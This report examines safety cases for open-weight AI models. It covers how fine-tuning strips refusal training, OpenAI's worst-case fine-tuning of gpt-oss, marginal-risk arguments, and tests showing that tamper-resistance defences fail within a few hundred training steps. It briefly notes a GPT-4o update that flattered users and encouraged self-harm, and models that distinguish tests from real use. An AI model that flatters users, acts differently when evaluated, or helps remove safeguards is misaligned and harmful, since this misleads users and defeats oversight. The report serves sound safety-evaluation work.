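# Safety cases for open-weight AI releases that cannot be recalled

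## What a safety case assumes, and what releasing the weights removes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Petrochemical plants, railways and aviation adopted it later, as accidents weakened confidence in the older approach of following fixed design rules. In several of these industries, a regulator must now approve the safety case before licensing a facility. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write safety cases too.

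An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek have released models this way. A safety case normally assumes that an operator can monitor the system, correct it and take it out of use. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release and cannot get it back.

### The definition and its conditions

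The usual definition of a safety case comes from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007). It requires a contractor to supply a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for the system's safety. The case covers only one specified application in one specified environment.

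The standard's definitions narrow this a good deal. A system is "safe" in a given application and environment if its risk there is tolerable or better, and reducing that risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The environment is all the outside conditions acting on the system, and the system itself can include people and procedures as well as software. Each system also has a duty holder, a ministry official responsible for managing its safety. A later issue of the standard, whose scope GlobalSpec's catalogue reproduces, applies to systems with identified duty holders and keeps a crown servant accountable for the risk to life.

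A defence safety case also has to stay true after the system enters service. If operating data refute it, the contractor must take remedial action. Under the ministry's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), project teams try to refute the case throughout the system's life, and may have to withdraw the system from service if they find strong counter-evidence. The case should be revised if, among other things, the operating environment changes or the system is used beyond its original design intent. With an open-weight model, both can happen within hours of the first download, on a computer the developer doesn't know about.

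Safety cases have critics even where they are routine. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also concede that some engineers believe safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training adjusts these numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a collection that can run to trillions of word fragments. Models pick up most of their core knowledge in this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,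 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. In refusal training, one use of fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. The model's knowledge of the subject mostly stays in the weights.

Anyone who holds the weights can therefore fine-tune the model to undo its safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals, so a user can break them by accident. Those models are old, but newer methods have not solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's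 *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards.

A safeguard here means any measure that stops people from using a capable model for harm. Refusal training is built into the weights, while filters and account checks operate outside them.

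### A small safety case, before and after release

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate them with an imaginary model. They offer the example as a sketch and do not claim it would be sufficient for any real system. The middle column below condenses their example, and the right-hand column gives this report's analysis of how publishing the weights would affect each line.

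| Part | The sketch for a hosted model | The same line after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Stated environment | Anyone with a free account reaches the model through the company's interface; an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff | Anyone runs it anywhere, and no one flags anything |
| Assumptions | A buffer for one year of better prompting and tooling, and for further training with over 10% of the original compute; past that, the developer writes a new case | Strangers decide how much further training happens; a new case does not recall the old model |
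| Top claim | The yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million | The same claim has to cover every modified copy for as long as copies exist |
| Sub-claims | The model crosses none of a list of capability red lines | No version that an attacker could plausibly make crosses them either |
| Evidence | Capability tests, outside testers' reports, a forecast of later improvements | All of this, repeated on deliberately modified versions |

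The assumptions row changes most. The developer of a hosted model controls who can train it further, so the 10% buffer is largely an assumption about the company's own conduct. For an open model, the buffer becomes a guess about the attacker budget, which is the money, compute, data, skill, time and outside tools that a safety claim assumes an attacker has. The imaginary model took 10^26 operations to pretrain, so the buffer is 10^25. Few criminals could pay for that much computing, but some states could, and the price keeps falling while the published weights remain available.

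Buhl and colleagues write in a footnote that they designed their framework mainly with internal deployment in mind, meaning use inside the company, although they list open release among the possible kinds of deployment.

### The kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond.

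A safety case can use four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause or enable the harm. In a control argument, the model could do the harm, but the restrictions around it, such as filters and monitoring, prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model would not do the harm even if it were capable and unrestricted. A developer who relies on a model's trained refusals is making this kind of argument. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser vouches for the model's safety, though in 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought no system came close to being credible enough.

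Later work has built on this scheme without replacing it. Feakins and colleagues list a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control safety case, both from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. They criticize AI safety cases for tending to start once the model exists and arguing that testers found nothing wrong with it. In established industries, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until decommissioning. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

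For open-weight models, that criticism makes the early choices matter more, because they are nearly all the developer can control. Meeting it would also require decommissioning, which no developer can do with an open model.

### The powers a developer loses

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access to a model as a spectrum, from internal use through hosted services to full publication of weights, data and code, and places the critical boundary where the weights become public. While a model is only hosted, the developer has roughly these powers.

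| Power over a hosted model | What it does | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | Lost: the user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Lets staff spot misuse as it develops | Lost |
| Customer checks and account bans | Keep out known abusers, and stop someone trying one trick after another | Lost: there is no account |
| Rate limits | Cap how much one user can ask | Lost: the user's own hardware sets the limit |
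| Patches | Correct a fault for everyone at once | Weak: the developer can publish a better version, but the old one still runs |
| Withdrawal | Ends all access | Lost for existing copies; closing the download page slows the spread |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August, the company could not have recalled the copies already downloaded, which were growing by more than three million a month.

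The table slightly overstates the losses. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run filters and close accounts on its own service, and most users never remove the safeguards that ship with a model. The UK AI Security Institute therefore thinks such safeguards are worth releasing, since they reduce accidental harm and stop unsophisticated abusers. These protections add little to a safety case about catastrophic misuse, which has to address people who will make the effort to get around them.

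### What remains

A developer still decides what goes into the training data. If the pretraining text contains little about making pathogens, the model starts out with little knowledge of the subject, and an attacker has to supply it, which takes more work than prompting the model past a refusal. The developer also decides what to train into the weights, including refusals and attempts at tamper resistance, the degree to which a property of the weights survives deliberate modification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This seems too narrow, since leaving out data also limits the model after release, until someone adds the data back.

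The developer can also release the model in stages, first to vetted testers, then as a hosted service, and finally as published weights, as happened with GLM-5.3, a 2026 open-weight release. At each stage before the last, it can stop if what it learns warrants it. Delay also gives defenders more time to prepare by lengthening the adaptation window, the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. The UK AI Security Institute also lists the option of keeping a high-risk system's weights closed.

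Licence terms still formally apply after the weights are released. Under the ministry's guidance on safety cases, when a project goes ahead with restrictions on use, the official in charge should consider how to enforce them. This is a useful test for a licence, which a developer can enforce to some extent against an identifiable company but hardly at all against an anonymous user.

The remaining protections are outside defences, meaning those run by someone other than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists examples: firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, software owners can find and patch weaknesses, and health agencies can stockpile vaccines. These defences work the same way whether the attacker's model is open or closed. But the report finds little concrete evidence on how effective they are against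 AI-related risks. A developer who relies on them includes in its safety case a component that it does not own and may not be able to inspect.

### Which arguments lose their support

In Clymer and colleagues' templates, control and trustworthiness arguments both begin with the prerequisite that the developer has secured the weights, so both fail at the first step if the weights are published. A deference argument is still possible in form, but the human or AI adviser would have to judge the same altered copies as everyone else and would need some other argument to base that judgment on.

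The inability argument is different because Clymer and colleagues define it for a model without restrictions, such as one that has been open-sourced. Testers playing the attacker first work out how someone could cause the harm. They then devise proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous steps, and fine-tune the model to perform them. If it still fails, the developer infers that it would also fail at the dangerous steps. OpenAI followed much the same logic before releasing gpt-oss, when it fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

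Even this argument is weaker for an open release. It requires the model to stay incapable while people modify it and build better tools around it. Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to support that claim. One is to keep monitoring the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which they say requires secure weights. The other, and the only one available for an open release, is to show a margin of safety. This means showing that the model falls well short of the dangerous capability, for instance because it manages only much easier versions of the task.

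Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate them strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. This is already a problem in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that hosts its model can respond this way, moving from an inability argument to a control argument. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months.

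Two other arguments do not depend on controlling the weights. A developer can argue that the marginal risk is small, that is, that the release adds little to what existing models and tools already make possible. This argument depends on what others have released, and if every developer uses it, total risk can rise even though each release seems to add little. A developer can also argue that outside defences will stop the harm even if the model helps with it, but it must then show that those defences will still work years later.

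Engineers who bury nuclear waste have to justify a step broadly similar to releasing weights, and they rely on passive safety, which needs no monitoring, maintenance or human action. Weights on a stranger's computer are harder to make safe in that sense, because the stranger can alter them and, unlike rock, can deliberately search for ways around the safeguards. Can any argument, whether from inability, marginal risk, outside defences or some combination of them, justify a release that no one can undo?

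## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the argument from worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. This method is called worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI used the results to argue that it could publish the weights, which makes gpt-oss one of the clearest examples of an inability argument for an open release.

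### The delay and the release

OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. It postponed the new one twice. The first delay, in June 2025, was unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman attributing it to something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July, a week before the new launch date, Altman delayed the model again. He wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, also wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

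OpenAI released the weights in two sizes on 5 August. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 21 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller on a machine with 16 GB. Both handle text only.

### The reasoning as a safety case

OpenAI's reasoning fits the form of a safety case well, though OpenAI did not call it one. The table reconstructs it. The top claim is inferred from the decision to release, and the others closely follow the model card.

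| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Publishing the weights does not significantly raise the risk of severe harm | The claims below |
| Starting point | As released, gpt-oss-120b is below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Standard capability tests |
| Sub-claim 1 | It stays below High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity, even after a capable attacker fine-tunes it | Tests of deliberately modified versions, which OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed |
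| Sub-claim 2 | It adds little to the biological capabilities of existing open models | The same biology tests, run on rival open models |

"High" is a capability level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to such harm. In biology, this means giving novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. The framework calls for safeguards on High models, but users can remove them from an open-weight model. If the model is below High, OpenAI can argue that it does not need these safeguards.

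OpenAI did not try to increase the model's self-improvement capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study behind both sub-claims, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that the model was far from High in that category and that they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. So in one of the three categories, the case rests on the researchers' judgment about what an attacker could do. They also say that they did not aim to settle how risky the release was. Their results "contributed to" the decision, alongside threat models and the available safeguards.

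### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They do not say how long the attacker has, although published weights stay available indefinitely.

This attacker differs less from a developer than it may seem. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption therefore depends less on computing than on the attacker lacking the know-how, the data and the money for the many experiments before a final training run.

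Simulating a well-funded expert is relevant to a biology threshold about novices because the expert only has to do the work once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and then anyone can download the unsafe version. The framework therefore measures an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, which is what OpenAI was trying to estimate.

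### Two kinds of further training

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to modify gpt-oss-120b in two ways. The first, anti-refusal training, rewarded the model for answering requests it would normally decline. The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions held up. OpenAI had expected this because other researchers had already removed refusals from many open models.

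The second kind aimed to raise the model's skill in one dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web, because its earlier research had found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. It also trained the model on specialist biology data, some of it from experts. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI used its best internal training methods throughout and did not release the modified models.

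### The biology results

The in-house biology tests compared the modified model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public one. The expert baselines are not comparable from row to row, since some use the experts' most common answer and others the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

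| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
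| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

The TroubleshootingBench result in the last row is awkward for sub-claim 2. The questions in this new benchmark came from protocols that scientists had used in their own labs and never put online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The original gpt-oss also beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin, so OpenAI's extra training does not explain the gap. OpenAI claims only that some other open model came close on "most" of the tests, which is accurate. But practical troubleshooting is arguably the skill a novice most lacks, and gpt-oss did advance what open models could do there, though it remained below the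 expert baseline.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The model card is a little more reassuring. It also covers SecureBio's work on design tasks and its manual probing, and reports that in this wider assessment the modified model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". SecureBio did not test Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2, which came out after it had finished.

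### The cybersecurity results

Further training helped much less here. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the modified model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points behind o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together, and no model completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The modified model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and found something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. Other ways of improving its performance, such as picking the best of several proposed next steps,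 added at most four points.

They also asked how far an attacker could get by trying again and again. They modelled the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts as

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how alike the attempts are. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent, and a 30% chance per attempt becomes 76% after four. If the model keeps failing in the same way, *α* is below 1 and each retry adds less. From the curve they fitted to the results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts would probably deter someone who is trying to stay hidden on a live system. But Wallace and colleagues concede that a well-resourced attacker could afford them when working offline, for example when searching open-source code for weaknesses.

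### How well the evidence supports sub-claim 1

Directly testing whether a model lets novices make a pathogen would be dangerous, so the researchers used o3 as a stand-in for the threshold. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the modified gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below High as well.

The comparison with o3 mostly supports OpenAI's case. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of the four in-house biology tests and on the cybersecurity tests, and about the same on SecureBio's. The case is weaker on how far o3 was below the High threshold, which the study does not estimate. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so by its own reckoning the threshold lay somewhere between two products it released that year. An open release needs a margin of safety, and a model that roughly matches o3 has only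 about as much margin as o3 had.

In biology, the argument depends heavily on the protocol debugging results, because the modified model was strong at answering written questions. OpenAI also notes that a text-only model is of limited use in lab work that requires visual observation. That is true of gpt-oss alone, but an attacker could pair it with a model that reads images, and Wallace and colleagues list combining models among the untested methods that might raise scores.

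Outside reviewers had some say in all this. OpenAI showed an early draft to SecureBio, to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. As a result it added training data on protocol debugging and built a new test whose answers were not online. Of the three urgent recommendations that it rejected, two bear directly on the argument:

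- The reviewers suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.
- They also suggested scoring closed models with each refusal counted as a failure, to see how far an open model could fill the gaps. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refuse harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious ones.

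The second reply is fair, but it shows a limit of the whole method. An open model is useful to an attacker partly because it will help with openly malicious requests and nobody is monitoring its use. Tests made of harmless proxy tasks cannot measure that advantage.

The effect of the pretraining data is harder to interpret. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the pretraining text and cut several general biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two performed about equally on biology. The researchers conclude that the filtering brought no easy safety gain, and that an attacker might therefore get little quick benefit from putting the biology data back.

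That second inference is shaky. The comparison is between two different models, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing it. Wallace and colleagues say that more pretraining, for instance on the documents that the filter removed, might raise the model's capabilities further. They did not try this, so the evidence for sub-claim 1 does not cover an attacker who does.

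OpenAI's researchers acknowledge other ways they may have underestimated an attacker. Their training sets were small, and the cybersecurity set included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, although other researchers have found that systems dividing the work among several agents do better. Anyone can still build such systems around the published weights.

### How well the evidence supports sub-claim 2

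Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but lacked the capacity to do the same to its rivals. They note that this makes their comparison conservative, because the same training would probably have raised the scores of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's model and made gpt-oss seem to add even less.

However, the same reasoning means that existing open models were more dangerous than their scores suggested. This supports the claim that gpt-oss adds little risk, but it also means the overall risk is higher than it seemed.

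Sub-claim 2 is also narrower than it might seem. The model card addresses only whether gpt-oss advances open models in biology. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss was compared only with o3, so the study doesn't show how it compared with other open models there. Wallace and colleagues also note that models with equal test scores may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, or in how often they hallucinate. A model that fits on one processor could be more useful to a small group than one that scores slightly higher but needs a cluster.

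### The marginal-risk argument

Sub-claim 2 is an example of the marginal-risk argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early version of that argument. It followed a policy brief that, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), had already called for comparing open models with closed models or earlier technologies.

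Their complaint was that researchers kept showing that open models could produce dangerous information without checking whether a web search would produce it too. They proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
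5. Work out how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied the steps to seven earlier studies, they found six incomplete. They stressed that those six could still be correct but were insufficient to show that open models had raised the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open image models could be fine-tuned on a particular person, non-experts could then use the result, and plausible defences were hard to find. They made both judgments in February 2024 and expected the answers to change as models and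 defences changed.

OpenAI's version is much narrower than theirs. It specifies an attacker and compares scores with other models, which covers step 1 and part of step 4. It does not examine how well existing biological defences work or how easily they could improve. OpenAI showed that gpt-oss adds little capability beyond what the open models it was compared with already offer, and inferred that it adds little risk. That inference is reasonable when the capabilities are nearly equal, but less so for a skill like lab troubleshooting, where gpt-oss was ahead.

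Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge two limits of their framework. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle a release decision alone. It also covers only risks that someone has already thought of, which is a serious gap when the decision cannot be reversed.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because the estimate of added risk depends on it. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but almost none compared with an open model released a month earlier. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model through a restricted service. That last comparison may be the most informative for an irreversible release, because it isolates the risk added by publishing the weights. OpenAI's closest approximation was to test o3 without refusals, but o3 is a different model from gpt-oss.

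### When small increments add up

The main objection to marginal-risk arguments is that small increases in risk add up, which the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability, serious harm becomes likely at 60, and everyone considers a gain of 3 points small. Seven releases, each 3 points better than the last, raise the best open score to 61, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model added little.

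Something like this happened on a small scale while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the open frontier. The increment looked smaller because two other companies had released models in the meantime.

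One reply is to set an absolute limit before measuring increments, as the 2025 report recommends. In the example, a limit of 60 would stop the seventh release however little it added. Wallace and colleagues accept this, and warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High without any single clear jump. Sub-claim 1 is OpenAI's absolute limit, so OpenAI's case does not depend on marginal risk alone. But where to set the limit is disputed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would set lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open model and no one can supervise them. By that standard, staying just under a threshold that also applies to hosted models would not be enough.

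Another reply is that a developer is responsible only for its own decision, and withholding a model prevents very little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. This seems right for a single release, but the objection is about what all developers do together. A shared limit could address that, but only if competitors also observe it, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not by itself bring about coordination.

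A third reply is that society's defences may improve along with the models. The dangerous level may then rise above 60 as DNA suppliers screen more orders or software owners patch faster. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes this approach, placing the threshold where the exposure a release creates exceeds what society can absorb. This makes sense in principle, but it gives developers a reason to raise the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. A developer who uses this reply should have to produce evidence that defences, not just models, have improved.

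### What has happened since

People began removing the refusals from gpt-oss soon after its release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of copies with the refusals removed. These copies do not undermine OpenAI's argument, which assumed from the start that refusals would not last. Copies trained to be much better at biology or hacking than OpenAI's own modified versions would undermine it, but Özcan and colleagues do not describe any.

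Their main criticism is that OpenAI made the decision by measuring against a moving target, using an internal framework, without external oversight. The first point repeats the accumulation objection. The last needs some qualification, since outside experts reviewed the method and SecureBio ran its own tests. But those reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI decided which advice to take, when the tests were sufficient and whether to release. The critics add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

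In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step for open releases. They also recommend testing again whenever the training data, tools or type of release changes materially. Retesting is useful before release, but developers can do little about a bad result afterward because they cannot recall the weights.

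Open models are now much more capable than gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, which set records for searching and browsing the web. Browsing accounted for much of the gain in OpenAI's biology experiment, so an attacker starting from a model like Kimi K2.5 may need to do less training on browsing. Next to these models gpt-oss looks even less significant, but a developer could say the same of any new model that only matches existing open ones.

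Sub-claim 1 has become harder to make for the strongest models. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and think dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Worst-case fine-tuning may reduce this problem because it rewards the model for doing the dangerous task well, but Wallace and colleagues did not study whether it does.

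They expected their argument to eventually stop working. If progress continued at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open models might reach High, and continued open releases would then probably need new methods, such as stronger defences in society and weights that resist harmful fine-tuning. A developer whose model tests as High after fine-tuning can no longer use sub-claim 1. It could still argue that other open models are just as dangerous, but without an absolute limit on risk, that argument would permit every later release.

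## Tamper-resistant and data-filtered models, and how much attack they were tested against

If fine-tuning makes a model too dangerous, its developer could try to build one that resists harmful fine-tuning, and researchers have tried two ways to do this. Tamper-resistant training alters the finished model so that later changes to its weights do not easily bring back harmful behaviour. Data filtering removes hazardous text from the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject. Both have had some success in tests, but how much depends heavily on the size of the attack.

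### Why the claim needs an attacker budget

A claim that an open-weight model is safe is informative only if it states the attacker budget it covers. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make an attack more burdensome, while almost every model withstands an attacker who gives up after one refusal. The highest budget worth considering is roughly the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, since an attacker who can pay that does not need the published weights.

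The budget has at least seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the claim should state | Risk of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processor time, or what it costs | An attack that sounds large may have cost very little |
| Training steps | How many times the attacker updates the weights | A defence may hold for 100 steps and fail at 1,000 |
| Data | How much relevant text the attacker has, and how good it is | Testers with poor data may credit the defence for their own failure |
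| Skill | Whether the attacker runs published tools or can invent methods | Standard attacks may fail where an expert would succeed |
| Attempts | How many methods and settings each attacker tries, and how many attackers there are | One failed try looks like resistance |
| Time | How long the attacker has, and from what date | Attacks get cheaper while the weights stay public |
| Help from other models | Which other models and search tools the attacker can use | They may supply what the weights lack |

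Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a ten-thousand-step attack may require little time or money. Gathering good training data could be harder, though they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

Few developers state a budget in this much detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic comes closest, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others write of "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or hacking. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open weights, have largely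 published nothing of this kind.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, an early and influential method, in 2024. During safety training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and trains the model to stay safe despite it. Many similar methods followed.

Papers that propose such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when people other than the inventors attack the same kinds of model, the best defences hold for only several hundred training steps. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because one step can process many examples. At 16 examples a step, 500 steps would cover 8,000. But the finding is still much less reassuring than the inventors' reports, because several hundred steps take very little compute.

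Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They concluded that even testing a defence properly is extremely difficult, and that the results can easily make it seem more durable than it is. This is partly because outcomes are sensitive to the attacker's training settings, such as how much each step changes the weights. A defence can hold under the settings its inventors tried and fail under others that an attacker would find by trial and error. Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models, which in practice means stating an attack budget and claiming nothing beyond it.

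*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested defences under the same conditions. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. For each attack on each model, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

The evaluation also counted only attacks that left the model useful, meaning that its score on a general knowledge test fell by a tenth or less. Without this condition, the search could produce a model that answered every harmful request with nonsense. In one such case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every one of the 21 models above 0.74.

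TAR did slightly better than most. The version its inventors released had a worst harm score 0.12 lower than the same model without the defense. But it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original model. About 8 points of that drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model damaged that much. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, using its default settings, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

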